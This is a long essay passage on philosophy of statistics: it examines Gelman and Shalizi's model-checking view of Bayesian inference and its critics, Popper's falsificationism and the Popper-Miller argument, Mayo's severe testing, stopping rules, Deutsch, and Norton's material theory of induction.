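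Both of the gambler's hypotheses treat the tosses as independent. The posterior shows that "fair" is much the better of the two, but it cannot show that both are bad. The choice of test statistic also matters. Every exact sequence of 20 fair tosses has a probability of 0.5²⁰, so the improbability of this particular sequence isn't evidence of anything. The number of switches is informative because only 2 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences have 19 of them.

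Some Bayesians complain that posterior predictive checks have little power to detect faults because they use the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Gelman is not very worried about this. For example, a model with a free parameter for the chance of heads will fit the number of heads almost automatically, so a check on that number will find nothing wrong. He thinks this is fine, because the model does fit that number. He is already sure that the model is false and runs checks to learn which features of the data it gets wrong.

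### The prior as an assumption

Subjective Bayesians usually take the prior to represent someone's opinion before seeing the data. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that the priors in applied work represent anyone's opinion. A prior spreads a total probability of 1 over the versions of a model, so it implies certainty that one of them is exactly true, though most statisticians are sure that none is.

They treat the prior as another assumption the statistician can test. The simulated data depend on the posterior, which depends on the prior, so a bad prior can show up as a misfit between the simulated and real data. They therefore see no need for Jaynes's search for the uniquely correct prior.

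They also think the prior stabilises estimates. After two heads in two tosses, an estimate based on the data alone would put the chance of heads at 100%. A uniform prior brings this down to 75%, by the rule of succession. Making the estimate less sensitive to the data introduces some bias but often makes it more accurate, especially when data are scarce. Several non-Bayesian techniques get a similar effect by penalising extreme estimates.

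Howson treated priors as premises that logic can't justify. Gelman and Shalizi agree that the calculation runs from premises to conclusions, but they use the conclusions to test the premises. A statistician who finds that the conclusions don't fit the data can reject her prior and start again with another, a step that conditionalization doesn't include.

Gelman and Shalizi also distrust posterior probabilities of whole models, partly for a technical reason. In a comment under his blog post *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, Gelman imagines a parameter that can be estimated precisely from the data and whose prior is a bell curve centred on zero. Raising the curve's standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 spreads the prior probability about ten times more thinly. If the estimate is fairly close to zero, the probability that the model gives to the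 data then falls about tenfold, and so do the model's odds relative to its rivals, even though the estimate hardly changes.

Gelman and Shalizi would rather combine rival models than choose between them. According to one theory of voting, people prefer the party closest to them on the issues. According to another, they prefer parties that lean the same way they do, only more strongly. Gelman and Shalizi would fit a larger model in which voters do some of both, and estimate how much each matters.

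### Voting by income and redistricting

Both of their main examples come from Gelman's research on American politics. In the first, he and his colleagues wanted to know how income affects voting in each of the 50 states. They began with this model of the probability that a survey respondent votes Republican:

Pr(Republican) = logit⁻¹(a_s + b x)

Here x is the respondent's income on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and a_s measures how Republican state s is overall. The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability. The slope b measures the effect of income and is the same for every state.

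When they plotted the fitted curves against the survey averages for each state, the two did not match. They replaced b with b_s, a separate slope for each state, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters is much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. This difference between states was the most interesting finding, and the first model had excluded it by giving every state the same slope. After the 2008 election, the new model also failed, particularly when they tried to estimate voting by ethnic group, so they expanded it again to allow for curves that were not straight on this scale and could even change direction.

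Gelman and Shalizi say that they found the varying slopes "not through any process of Bayesian induction but rather through model checking". They never computed the posterior probability that any of the models was true. Bayesian inference was still essential to the project as they carried it out. Some states had few respondents, but the Bayesian model could give reasonable estimates for them by using data from the others. This made it practical to fit a model with 50 slopes, and graphs then showed where even that model failed.

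The second example is a study of legislative redistricting that Gelman and the political scientist Gary King published in 1994. They measured how far each state legislature's electoral map favoured one party before and after an election year. Some states redrew their districts in between and others did not. The standard model for this kind of data fits two parallel lines, one for each group of states, and treats the distance between the lines as the effect of redistricting, so the only question is which party gained.

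When Gelman and King graphed the data, the lines were clearly not parallel. Bias before the election predicted bias afterwards well in states that kept their districts, but much less well in states that redrew them, because redistricting had moved the bias towards zero. The main effect of redistricting was to make elections fairer to both parties, which a model with parallel lines could not have shown.

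A committed Bayesian could say that Gelman and King should have included the model with unequal slopes from the start, with a suitable prior, and that updating would then have favoured it. This is probably true, but they included it only after seeing the graph. Their example is evidence about how statisticians find models worth including, which they have to do before any updating. It does not show that the final comparison of two stated models must be non-Bayesian.

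### Whether Bayesian inference is specially inductive

Gelman and Shalizi go further and argue that Bayesian inference is no more inductive than rival methods. They claim that no reasonable meaning of "inductive" includes Bayesian inference but excludes the others.

If induction means reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, then frequentist statistics and the trial and error of animals are also induction. So is the rule "pick a model at random, keep it until its errors add up to too much, then pick another at random", which Gelman and Shalizi say can work surprisingly well in some circumstances. Even absurd rules would count, such as changing one's estimate whenever the last digits of the data add up to 13.

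In a more demanding sense, an inductive method should lead to the truth as evidence accumulates, much as valid deduction leads from true premises to true conclusions. Gelman and Shalizi reply that following Bayes' rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Every proof they know of that a Bayesian method converges to the truth either assumes that some non-Bayesian method does so for the same problem or makes assumptions that imply it, so convergence does not set Bayesian methods apart.

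Deriving Bayesian updating from axioms of rational belief and decision, as a Bayesian might instead do, would not show that it is inductive. If updating follows from axioms, a person's prior and data logically entail her posterior, so the step is a deduction. Gelman and Shalizi add that people can write axioms for many learning methods, including every method that a computer can run. To prefer the Bayesian axioms, one would need to know that they lead to good results, which again raises the question of convergence.

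The mathematical study of learning includes theorems that apply to Bayesian updating with very weak assumptions. Some still assume that future data will come from the same sort of source as past data. Others assume nothing about the source, but guarantee only that the Bayesian's past predictions were almost as good as those of the best single model she considered. They guarantee nothing about cases she has not yet observed.

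According to Gelman and Shalizi, a pollster is justified in drawing conclusions about millions of voters from a sample of a thousand because she chose the thousand at random, and because of deductions about how random samples behave. They borrow from the philosopher John Norton the idea that particular facts of this kind, rather than any general principle, support inductions.

This argument works well against the claim that Bayesian inference is the only inductive method, but less well against Howson, who had already conceded that a Bayesian's conclusions contain nothing beyond her priors and her data. Howson agrees with Gelman and Shalizi about how the calculation works, but he calls it inductive logic because it governs uncertain beliefs, while they call it deduction within a model. Their real disagreement is about whether good reasoning from evidence includes anything beyond this calculation,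 and the alternating coin example supports Gelman and Shalizi's view that it does.

Gelman and Shalizi also give the third reading too little attention. They assume that a rule of reasoning must be justified by its results, which many defenders of the rationality claim would deny. Someone who accepts the Bayesian axioms because incoherent credences seem irrational in themselves need not appeal to results.

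### Whether model checking can be Bayesian

The journal published the article in 2013 with five replies. The psychologist Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agreed that checking is important but thought that Gelman and Shalizi had conceded too much by calling it non-Bayesian. He generated 50 data points from a gentle curve, with a few extreme outliers, and fitted a straight line to them, although the curve was visible on a graph. He then devised a test statistic for the curve, which compared the two end points with the two middle ones, and got a posterior predictive p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the straight line by the usual standards.

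Kruschke next fitted a larger model that allowed for both curvature and outliers. Its posterior put the curvature between about 0.20 and 0.26 with 95% probability, well away from the 0 of a straight line. When he checked the larger model for faults, he noticed what might be a slight twist in the outliers and invented a statistic to test for it. This time the p-value was 0.032, low enough for many researchers to reject the model, even though it had generated the data. He concluded that researchers who want to reject a model can keep inventing statistics until one gives a low enough p-value, and that they should instead add the suspected pattern to a larger model and estimate it with Bayesian methods.

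The same remedy works for the alternating coin. Suppose the gambler adds the hypothesis that every toss is the opposite of the one before. The observed sequence has a probability of 0.5 under this hypothesis, since only the first toss is uncertain. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the hypothesis would have a posterior of about 0.999, and even with a prior of 1 in a million, its posterior would be slightly over one half. Once the gambler includes the right hypothesis, ordinary updating quickly raises its probability.

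However, something has to prompt the gambler to add it. In his own example, Kruschke noticed the curve on a graph before he had a model for it. He suggests that this step may be Bayesian too, because some cognitive scientists think that perception works by Bayesian inference over a large stock of familiar patterns. For example, people see a shaded disc as a bump or a hollow depending on which edge is lighter, apparently because they assume that light comes from above. Even if noticing patterns is Bayesian, that would be a fact about how brains work. The induction claim would still need a separate argument that the patterns people recognise, and the weight they give them, are the right ones.

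A reader named Tom made a similar objection in the comments on Gelman's blog. He suggested that when a statistician rejects a model because it fits badly, she is really judging that a much more probable model must be easy to find. The check would then be a quick approximation to a Bayesian calculation over a larger set of models. Gelman answered that this might be a fruitful view, and that an overarching Bayesian approach might even be best, but that it wasn't what he was doing. He was defending the article as a description of his practice, which leaves open whether an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and imagination would need checks. Many Bayesians have such a reasoner in mind when they defend the rationality claim.

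Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, wanted to keep posterior comparisons between models and add model checking. They pointed out that data can't strictly contradict a model that only makes some results improbable, so Gelman and Shalizi need a theory of how improbable a result must be to justify rejecting the model. They also argued that if the prior is only a stabilising device and not a real probability, it is unclear what the posterior means, and therefore what the p-values that Gelman and Shalizi compute from it mean. In their work in psychology, Morey and his colleagues often have two very different theories that both fit imperfectly, and checking each one separately doesn't show which is better.

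Morey, Romeijn and Rouder suggest using odds to avoid overconfidence. A scientist can say that the data favour model A over model B by a million to one without saying that A has a 99.9999% chance of being true, because odds between two models imply nothing about models she has not considered. This is a sensible way to report a comparison, but it gives up the idea that the posterior measures how confident she should be in a hypothesis, which was much of the attraction of the Bayesian view. They also accept that thinking of new models lies outside Bayesian confirmation theory and that no one should expect the theory to cover all of data analysis, so they are defending something weaker than the claim that Bayesian inference is the same thing as induction.

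The other replies questioned Gelman and Shalizi's alternative. Borsboom and Haig (2013), in *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church*, agreed that a person can use Bayesian statistics without accepting the philosophy. They added that a person can also accept the philosophy without using the statistics, for example by running a frequentist test and using the result to update her credence in a theory. They thought that revising a model often involves inferring the best explanation of a misfit, which is neither deduction nor Bayesian updating. Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, welcomed the emphasis on testing but warned that a failed check shows only that something is wrong in the prior or the likelihood. Before concluding from a misfit that the model needs varying slopes, for example, a researcher has to rule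 out other explanations.

The statistician Stephen Senn admired the applied work but asked whether it made sense in theory. A second Bayesian who believed in the final voting model from the beginning, and had the same prior for its parameters, would end up with exactly the same posterior as Gelman, who reached that model after rejecting others. Senn asked whether both posteriors could be valid, and thought they might be about equally valid in this case because Gelman had ended up with the more flexible model. He worried more about what would have happened if the simple model had passed its check. Gelman might then have overstated his certainty by reporting results as if he knew that all the slopes were equal, when the data were also compatible with slopes that differed somewhat.

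In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi noted that none of the replies defended the view they had attacked, that a single process of Bayesian induction covers everything. This carries some weight, although five commentaries by people interested in data analysis are a small and unrepresentative sample. Gelman and Shalizi accepted most of the criticisms. They had no good rule for deciding when a misfit between model and data is large enough to matter, or what to do about it, and called this a gap in both their practical tools and their philosophy. They agreed with Senn that choosing a model by its fit changes the statistical properties of the whole procedure, but did not know how much this matters.

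They took Kruschke's suggestion further with a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence that does Bayesian data analysis. In 2013 they thought such a system could easily compute posteriors and could perhaps expand its models by combining parts from a stock list. But they found it hard to imagine how it would judge whether simulated data looked enough like real data without something inside it to do what a human does when looking at a graph. They acknowledged that this comparison might itself be Bayesian and said they would be interested in automating it.

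Gelman had already admitted to an inconsistency in his 2011 article. He was willing to compute a posterior for a continuous parameter but not for a discrete set of models. Yet if he restricted the parameter to whole numbers on a fine enough scale, each value would look like a separate model, and the results would barely change. He could not say exactly where estimating a parameter ends and choosing between models begins. He thought every other statistical philosophy had comparable problems, including subjective Bayesianism, since no one can express everything they know as a prior.

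In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi also concede to Senn that they could undoubtedly have achieved similar results in their voting research with other methods, which bears directly on the argument from success. They needed a method that could combine surveys with census and election data, could grow more complex as more data arrived, and had some way of preventing wild estimates. Bayesian inference does all of this conveniently and supplies predictions that are easy to check, but they call these advantages "second-order benefits".

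## The view that science tests hypotheses and does not make them probable

Gelman and Shalizi look for faults in their models but still compute posteriors for the quantities in them. Karl Popper thought that scientists had no use for the probability of a hypothesis. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934), he proposed asking which tests a hypothesis has survived instead of how probable it is.

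Popper agreed with Hume that nobody can justify induction, and he also argued against any principle that would license it. Suppose scientists use such a principle to infer theories from observations. If experience can refute the principle, it does so every time one of these theories turns out to be false, which happens repeatedly as science advances. If experience can't refute the principle, scientists have to take it on faith. Popper thought they could do without one by guessing theories and trying to refute them.

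Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived serious attempts to refute it. The number of successes matters less than how easily the theory could have failed. People have seen many black crows, but Popper considered Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron better corroborated than "all crows are black". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap translated Popper's term as "degree of confirmation". Popper accepted this translation at first but dropped it after Carnap began using the term to mean probability.

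### Why bold theories are improbable

"All planets move in ellipses" entails "Mars moves in an ellipse". The second is true in every possibility where the first is true, so the first can't be more probable. No evidence can change this, because conditionalization only removes possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest. But the first statement has more content, and astronomers can test it on every planet. Popper wrote that if you value high probability, "you must say very little—or better still ...". He concluded that the more testable hypothesis never has the higher probability, whatever the evidence.

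The physicist who followed Eddington's eclipse results in 1919 ended up with a credence of 0.69 in general relativity and a higher credence in the measurements. If she had wanted only probable beliefs, she would have kept the measurements and ignored the theory. Popper made this point against Keynes, who thought that a generalization becomes more probable the less it says. Popper could not see why, on that view, anyone should generalize at all.

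The argument shows that scientists want more than high probability, which few Bayesians deny. But scientists can want bold hypotheses and still care how probable they are, just as an investor who wants high returns still has reason to consider the risk that usually comes with them. The inequality is also guaranteed only when one hypothesis entails the other. General relativity and Newton's theory contradict each other, so the bolder of the two can become the more probable.

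Bayesians can also account for Popper's preference for risky tests, since a surprising prediction that comes true raises a hypothesis's probability more than a safe one does. To reject this account, Popper needed to argue that even a rise in probability isn't inductive support.

### The Popper-Miller argument

Popper and Miller (1983) offered such an argument in *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*. They measured the support that evidence E gives a hypothesis H by the change in probability, P(H | E) − P(H), and divided H into two parts, "H or E" and "H or not-E". If both parts are true, H must be true, because E and not-E cannot both be true.

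At least one of the two parts must be true, so their probabilities always sum to 1 plus the probability of H. The change in the probability of H is therefore the sum of the changes in the probabilities of its parts.

Learning E makes "H or E" certain, so the probability of this part rises by 1 − P(H or E), which is never negative. "H or not-E" is false only if E is true and H is false, so its probability beforehand is 1 − P(E)(1 − P(H | E)). For someone who has learned E, it is true only if H is, so its probability is P(H | E). The change is

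P(H | E) − [1 − P(E)(1 − P(H | E))] = −(1 − P(H | E))(1 − P(E))

Neither bracket on the right can be negative, so the whole expression is never positive. For the physicist, H is general relativity and E is a result near 1.75 arcseconds.

| | Before the eclipse | After the eclipse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.100 | 0.690 | +0.590 |
| H or E | 0.145 | 1 | +0.855 |
| H or not-E | 0.955 | 0.690 | −0.265 |

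Popper and Miller split a hypothesis H into two claims, "H or E" and "H or not-E", where E is the evidence. The first follows from E, so they treated E's support for it as deductive. They took the second to be everything in H that goes beyond E, and E can only lower the probability of that claim. They concluded that all probabilistic support is deductive, and that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis it does not entail.

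Nobody disputes the algebra, but most critics reject this description of "H or not-E". The statement means "if E, then H", which is automatically true whenever E is false. The physicist gave it a probability of 0.955 before the eclipse mainly because she thought E, a result near 1.75, was unlikely. The eclipse ruled out the possibility that E was false, so the statement's probability fell even though she had become much more confident in general relativity. Howson makes a related point with the example of the reddening of light, which "H or not-E" does not entail.

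The statistician I. J. Good (1990), in *A Suspicious Feature of the Popper/Miller Argument*, applied the same reasoning to evidence that undermines a hypothesis. The result seemed absurd, because such evidence still proves "H or E". Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* defends Popper and Miller with an example from geometry. If H is Euclid's geometry, and the evidence E is that his parallel postulate is false but his other axioms are true, then "H or E" consists of the other axioms, and it makes sense to say that they survive.

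The same example counts against Popper and Miller in another way. Here "H or not-E" means only that the parallel postulate is true if the other axioms are. Pythagoras' theorem doesn't follow from that statement, even though it goes beyond the evidence. Popper and Miller conceded the facts in such examples. They replied that their critics had not produced positive support without some deductive connection, and challenged believers in induction to find a better definition of what goes beyond the evidence. As Intellectual Mathematics points out, this reply doesn't defend the definition their own proof depends on.

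Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, argued that even the support for "H or E" is not purely deductive. In his example, one person's credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.6 on learning E, while another's falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The probability of "H or not-E" falls by 0.2 for both. The probability of "H or E" rises to 1 for both, because E entails it, but the rise is 0.3 for the first person and 0.1 for the second. The logical relations are the same in both cases, so they can't explain this difference, which depends on what each person believed before.

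*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) gives a more general diagnosis. If the support for a hypothesis is the sum of the support for its two parts, and one part gets more support than the whole, the other must get negative support. This would be true of any measure of support, so Popper and Miller's result tells us little about induction in particular. It does show that if support is measured by a rise in probability, evidence can support a hypothesis while counting against something the hypothesis entails, which is odd.

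Popper also had trouble explaining why anyone should rely on well-tested theories. An engineer who uses tested mechanics to design a bridge expects it to work next year, but corroboration is only a report on past tests. Popper said he shared the faith that the world has regularities and could hardly conceive of practical action without it, but he declined to argue for it. The engineer can therefore use his method to rule out theories that have failed, but it gives her no reason to trust the rest.

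Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, admires Popper for accepting Hume's argument and giving up induction. Bertrand Russell and Hans Reichenbach also accepted the argument, but kept induction in ways Norton considers contrived. But Norton thinks Popper's account fails as a description of science. When sceptics attacked evolutionary theory and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published careful explanations of why the evidence supports both. Norton finds inductive inferences throughout these explanations.

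### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo keeps Popper's emphasis on testing, but she thinks that passing a good test gives a claim real support. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, says that data warrant a claim with severity if they meet two conditions:

1. The data agree with the claim.
2. The claim would probably not have passed the test so well if it were false.

Mayo argues that a high probability does not show that anyone has tested a claim well. Suppose an inspector declares a boiler safe without looking inside. If 99% of boilers of that make are safe, his claim is probably true, but his inspection provides no evidence for it, because he would have said the same about a dangerous boiler. A Bayesian can agree that the inspection provides no evidence, since it does not change the probability that the boiler is safe.

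Her numerical example uses 100 measurements with an average of 2 and a standard error of 1, so such averages typically miss the true mean by about 1. To find the severity of the claim that the true mean exceeds some value, she calculates the probability of getting an average of 2 or less if the true mean were exactly that value. The table compares her results with posteriors from two priors, a flat one and a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

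| Claim about the true mean | Severity | Posterior, flat prior | Posterior, bell-curve prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exceeds 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| It exceeds 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| It exceeds 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| It exceeds 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

An ordinary significance test would show only that an average this high would be improbable if the true mean were 0 or below, and a careless reader might take that as evidence of a larger mean than the data support. The severity figures show that the data are good evidence for a mean above 0 but poor evidence for one above 2.

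Severity also helps interpret results that are not significant. *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2018) describes a test of whether a mean exceeds 150, with an average reading of 151 and a standard error of 1. The excess is small enough to be chance, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the true mean is 150 or less. The claim that the mean is at most 150.5 has a severity of only about 0.3, while the claim that it is at most 153 has a severity of 0.97.

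Mayo acknowledges that posteriors can match error probabilities in tests like this if the prior is spread widely enough, as in the table. But she considers a severity of 0.8 poor evidence for a claim, because a false claim could have done as well one time in five, whereas a posterior of 0.8 might be fairly good grounds for believing it. A claim and its denial can also both have low severity if the test's assumptions fail, while their probabilities must sum to 1.

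The last column of the table shows where the disagreement matters in practice. A Bayesian who has good reason to expect small effects is only 50% confident that the mean exceeds 1. She would object that Mayo throws away relevant information. Mayo would reply that the Bayesian's figure mixes what the test has shown with her prior beliefs, so other people can't tell how well she has tested the claim.

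Severity has its own problem with large samples. According to *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, severity does not converge unless the threshold for passing rises with the sample size. Suppose the true mean is exactly 0 and a researcher accepts any claim with a severity of at least 0.95. In 5% of samples, however large, she will accept the false claim that the mean exceeds 0. A suitable rising threshold fixes this, but the definition of severity does not specify one.

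### Nine heads and three tails

Mayo and the Bayesians disagree most sharply about whether it matters when an experimenter planned to stop collecting data. Suppose he tosses a coin 12 times and gets nine heads and three tails, with a tail on the last toss. To test whether the coin favours heads, a frequentist calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the coin is fair. For that she must know what other results he could have got.

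If he had planned 12 tosses, she counts the sequences with nine or more heads, which make up 299 of the 4,096 possible, so the p-value is 0.073. If he had planned to stop at the third tail, she needs the probability of at least nine heads before that tail. This happens if the first 11 tosses include no more than two tails, which is true of 67 of the 2,048 possible sequences, so the p-value is 0.033. *The likelihood principle*, a textbook chapter, gives the same two p-values. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is significant under the second plan but not the first.

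For a Bayesian, the two plans make no difference. *The likelihood principle* shows that if θ is the chance of heads, the probability of the result is 220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The factors 220 and 55 don't depend on θ, so they cancel in Bayes' theorem. The gambler who gave equal priors to a fair coin and one that lands heads 80% of the time will be about 81% confident of bias under either plan. This illustrates the likelihood principle, which holds that the likelihoods contain all the evidence the data provide about θ, and that multiplying them all by the same constant doesn't change that evidence.

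Bayesians consider the frequentist verdict irrational because the coin did the same thing in both cases. The experimenter's plan did not affect any toss, so it shouldn't affect what the tosses say about the coin. If he died without telling anyone his plan, a frequentist could not give a p-value, even with a complete record of the tosses. (A Bayesian would take the plan into account if it revealed something about the coin, for example that the experimenter already knew it was biased.)

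Mayo considers it irrational to ignore the plan, because a researcher can use it to guarantee a misleading result. Suppose the true mean is 0, and a researcher keeps taking measurements until their average is at least two standard errors from 0. This is certain to happen eventually, and an ordinary test would then give a significant result. Even ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%. Mayo points out that the same method can ensure that a Bayesian's 95% interval excludes the true value. The claim that the mean differs from 0 has then passed a test it could not fail, which Mayo's second condition forbids.

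A Bayesian can reply that this works only against certain priors. A flat prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that the mean is exactly 0, so someone who takes that hypothesis seriously should not use one. The gambler, who gave the fair coin a prior of 0.5, is much better protected. Suppose the coin is fair, and she plans to stop as soon as the tosses are at least 20 times as probable on the biased hypothesis as on the fair one. The probabilities of all the sequences that would make her stop sum to at most 1 if the coin is biased. Each sequence is at most 1/20 as probable if the coin is fair, so their probabilities then sum to at most 1/20. However long she continues, she has at most a 5% chance of being misled to this extent.

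This is a good answer to the charge that Bayesians can always be fooled. However, it defends Bayesian inference by showing how seldom it misleads people, and the likelihood principle treats that kind of fact as irrelevant once the data are in. The FDA's demand for error rates in Bayesian trials reflects the same concern with how often a method misleads. Companies would like to stop a trial when the results favour them, so a regulator has good reason to care about their plans even if a lone gambler does not.

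Not all Bayesians follow the likelihood principle either. Some objective Bayesians use a rule from Harold Jeffreys that derives the prior from the design of the experiment. After nine heads and three tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.73 under this rule if the experimenter planned 12 tosses, and 0.76 if he planned to stop at the third tail. These Bayesians avoid basing the prior on personal opinion, but their conclusions depend on the stopping plan.

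### Explanations instead of credences

The physicist David Deutsch returns to Popper's stricter view that successful predictions don't support a theory at all. In *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory* (2016), he treats a scientific theory as an explanation that describes what exists, how it behaves, and how this accounts for what people observe. An explanation is bad if it seems not to account for what it should explain, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to fit anything. Scientists reject most theories for such faults without doing an experiment.

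Deutsch thinks experiments are useful because they can produce new results that an existing theory fails to explain. Even then, he thinks scientists should not consider the theory refuted until they have a good rival that explains at least as much. A result that agrees with the theory is just one more thing the theory explains, and it can help the theory only indirectly, by creating a problem for a rival.

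Deutsch, in *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science*, argues that whatever scientists are trying to maximize can't be a probability. The theory that the sun is powered by nuclear fusion explains why the sun shines. If it had a probability of 0.9, its negation would have a probability of 0.1, and so would have some of what scientists are trying to maximize, even though it explains nothing. Deutsch also points out that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet physicists learn a great deal from the two together. Physicists expect to replace both theories one day, and so believe that both are false, but their deepest knowledge is in the theories, not their negations.

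These arguments work against anyone who thinks that the goal of science is to have high credences in true theories, but they do not refute the rationality claim. A physicist can value a theory for its boldness or for what it explains and also have a credence that it is true. A Bayesian could also give high credence to the statement that quantum theory is approximately right about atoms, which is consistent with general relativity being approximately right about planets. Deutsch's followers object that this replaces an explanation with a list of successful predictions. That would be true if "approximately right" meant only that the predictions work, but the Bayesian can include approximate claims about what atoms are and how they behave.

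Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, argues that a Bayesian can do everything a follower of Popper can do, and more. She can reject a theory when it gives the observed result a probability of zero, and she can add Deutsch's ideas about explanation to her method. She can also say how far a less decisive result supports a theory, whereas Popper's followers can't say that anyone should believe a theory to any degree. This argument does not settle the matter, since Deutsch thinks the extra probabilities are a mistake, but it gives him a reason to identify a scientific problem that he can solve and a Bayesian cannot.

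Deutsch's example is the many-worlds version of quantum theory, on which every possible result of an experiment happens in some branch of reality. The theory therefore seems untestable, because it predicts whatever result a physicist sees. Deutsch replies that if one result keeps occurring, the many-worlds theory does not explain why, but a rival that predicts that result does. Bradley asks why the many-worlds theory fails to explain the result, given that it entails that the result will happen. He finds only circular definitions, on which the theory fails to explain the result because it fails to account for it.

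## The view that induction has no universal rules

Unlike Popper, John Norton keeps induction, but he gives up the search for a universal principle behind it. According to his material theory of induction, an inductive inference is good because of facts about its subject matter, not because it fits a general pattern or calculus. Gelman and Shalizi borrowed from him the idea that particular facts support inductions. If Norton is right, the induction claim is false, and so is any rival claim that replaces Bayesian updating with another single method.

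### Crystals and melting points

Norton (2010), in *There Are No Universal Rules for Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. The first is that because this sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, all samples do. The second is that because the temperature in Pittsburgh at noon on the first day of the millennium had a certain value, it will have the same value on the first day of every millennium. Only the first is any good. Norton thinks this is entirely because chemical elements are generally uniform in their physical properties and the weather isn't.

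In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton gives a longer example from Marie Curie's work. She processed several tons of uranium ore residue and carried out thousands of crystallizations to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride. In her 1903 dissertation, she reported that its crystals have "exactly the same appearance" as those of barium chloride. She meant all crystals of radium chloride, although she had seen only specks of it. Ernest Rutherford repeated the statement ten years later as an established fact.

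The pattern "some As are B, so all As are B" does not explain their confidence. By the same pattern, Curie could have concluded from her samples that all radium chloride is in Paris. Table salt usually forms cubes but can also form octahedra, so a chemist generalizes only the family of shapes to which a crystal belongs. Chemists had spent a century working out these families, building on the work of René Just Haüy, who held that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. This principle usually holds, but later chemists found exceptions, such as carbon, which crystallizes as both graphite and diamond. Curie's comparison with barium chloride protected her against such exceptions. Radium and barium are so alike chemically that if radium chloride had a second form, barium chloride would probably have a matching one.

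Howson answered Mill that one instance is enough when no plausible alternative remains, but he took judgements of plausibility as given. Norton explains where these judgements come from. Chemists know which alternatives are plausible because they know chemistry, and they reduce the risk of an inference by learning more chemistry.

A critic could object that "generally, X, so X in this case" is itself a universal rule. Norton replies that "generally" means something different each time. With crystals, the risk is that a substance takes more than one form. When we infer that a newly found asteroid orbits in the same direction as the Earth, the risk is that it formed differently from most of the solar system. This reply is not decisive, since rules of deduction also apply to very different subjects. But a valid deduction is equally safe in chemistry and astronomy, while the strength of these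 two inferences depends on facts that the rule leaves out.

A Bayesian could put Haüy's principle into her prior, and Norton works through a calculation of this kind. Let H be the hypothesis that all samples of a new salt belong to a certain family, and let q be the probability that a sample would appear to belong to it if H were false. If the samples are independent, n samples that all appear to belong multiply the odds on H by 1/qⁿ. Starting from even odds, three such samples raise the probability of H to 89% if q is 0.5 and to 99.9% if q is 0.1, but nothing Curie knew determined q. Norton adds that the calculation can begin only after someone has found the right way to describe crystals, which he considers the most important part of the induction.

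The example shows that a Bayesian calculation would have added little to Curie's reasoning, not that it would have been wrong. Many Bayesians would accept rough numbers if the conclusion held across a reasonable range of them. To refute the induction claim, Norton needs cases that the probability calculus cannot handle, or a general argument that such cases must exist.

### The argument from contingent restrictions

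The general argument concerns every calculus of induction, including the probability calculus. It has five steps.

1. An inductive logic must restrict what can happen more than logical consistency does. Otherwise, it could never favour one possibility over another that fits the evidence equally well.
2. A restriction of this kind is contingent, which means that it could be false without contradiction.
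3. There are therefore conceivable domains in which the restriction fails, and the logic does not apply there.
4. No contingent fact both holds in every domain and is definite enough to support inductions in all of them.
5. So different domains require different inductive logics.

In Norton's example, people infer from a long run of snowy winters that the next will be snowy. If the climate is stable, this is a good inference, even though an unusual winter may prove its conclusion wrong. If the climate is warming, the inference is bad from the start. The fourth step relies on past failures to find one fact that would support every induction. Mill proposed that nature is uniform, but most of nature is not, and nobody has managed to specify which parts are. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that every version of the principle is "either too strong to be true or else too weak to be useful".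 Someone could join all the local facts into one enormous fact, but to use it in chemistry, she would still have to pick out the facts about chemistry.

The first step is the most open to challenge, because the probability axioms constrain people's beliefs and no course of events can break them. A dry day, for example, does not contradict someone whose credence in rain was 0.9. In *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of his book, Norton answers that even subjective Bayesians expect conditionalization on enough evidence to concentrate a person's credence on the true theory. The evidence is finite and the theory covers infinitely many cases, so this is inductive inference, and it would fail in some worlds.

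But that expectation depends on both the calculus and the person's prior. Two people who obey the same axioms can draw opposite conclusions from seeing a hundred black ravens. If the axioms and conditionalization allow this, any restriction on what the world is like must come from the priors. Howson could therefore accept Norton's conclusion about inferences that go beyond the evidence. He thinks the calculus is universal because, like deductive logic, it adds nothing to its premises. Norton's argument is more damaging to the view that a calculus with a fixed rule for choosing priors can distinguish good inductions from bad ones in every domain.

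It also does not refute the rationality claim, because a norm such as probabilism could apply to everyone without describing any fact about nature. Norton also argues that the proofs of probabilism are circular, but a norm can be correct even if every proof of it fails.

### Wine and water

An old puzzle about the principle of indifference is a more direct test. A goblet contains wine and water, and all anyone knows is that the ratio of wine to water is between 0.5 and 2. The probability that there is no more wine than water is 1/3 if we spread probability evenly over that ratio, but 2/3 if we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, even though both ratios describe the same mixture.

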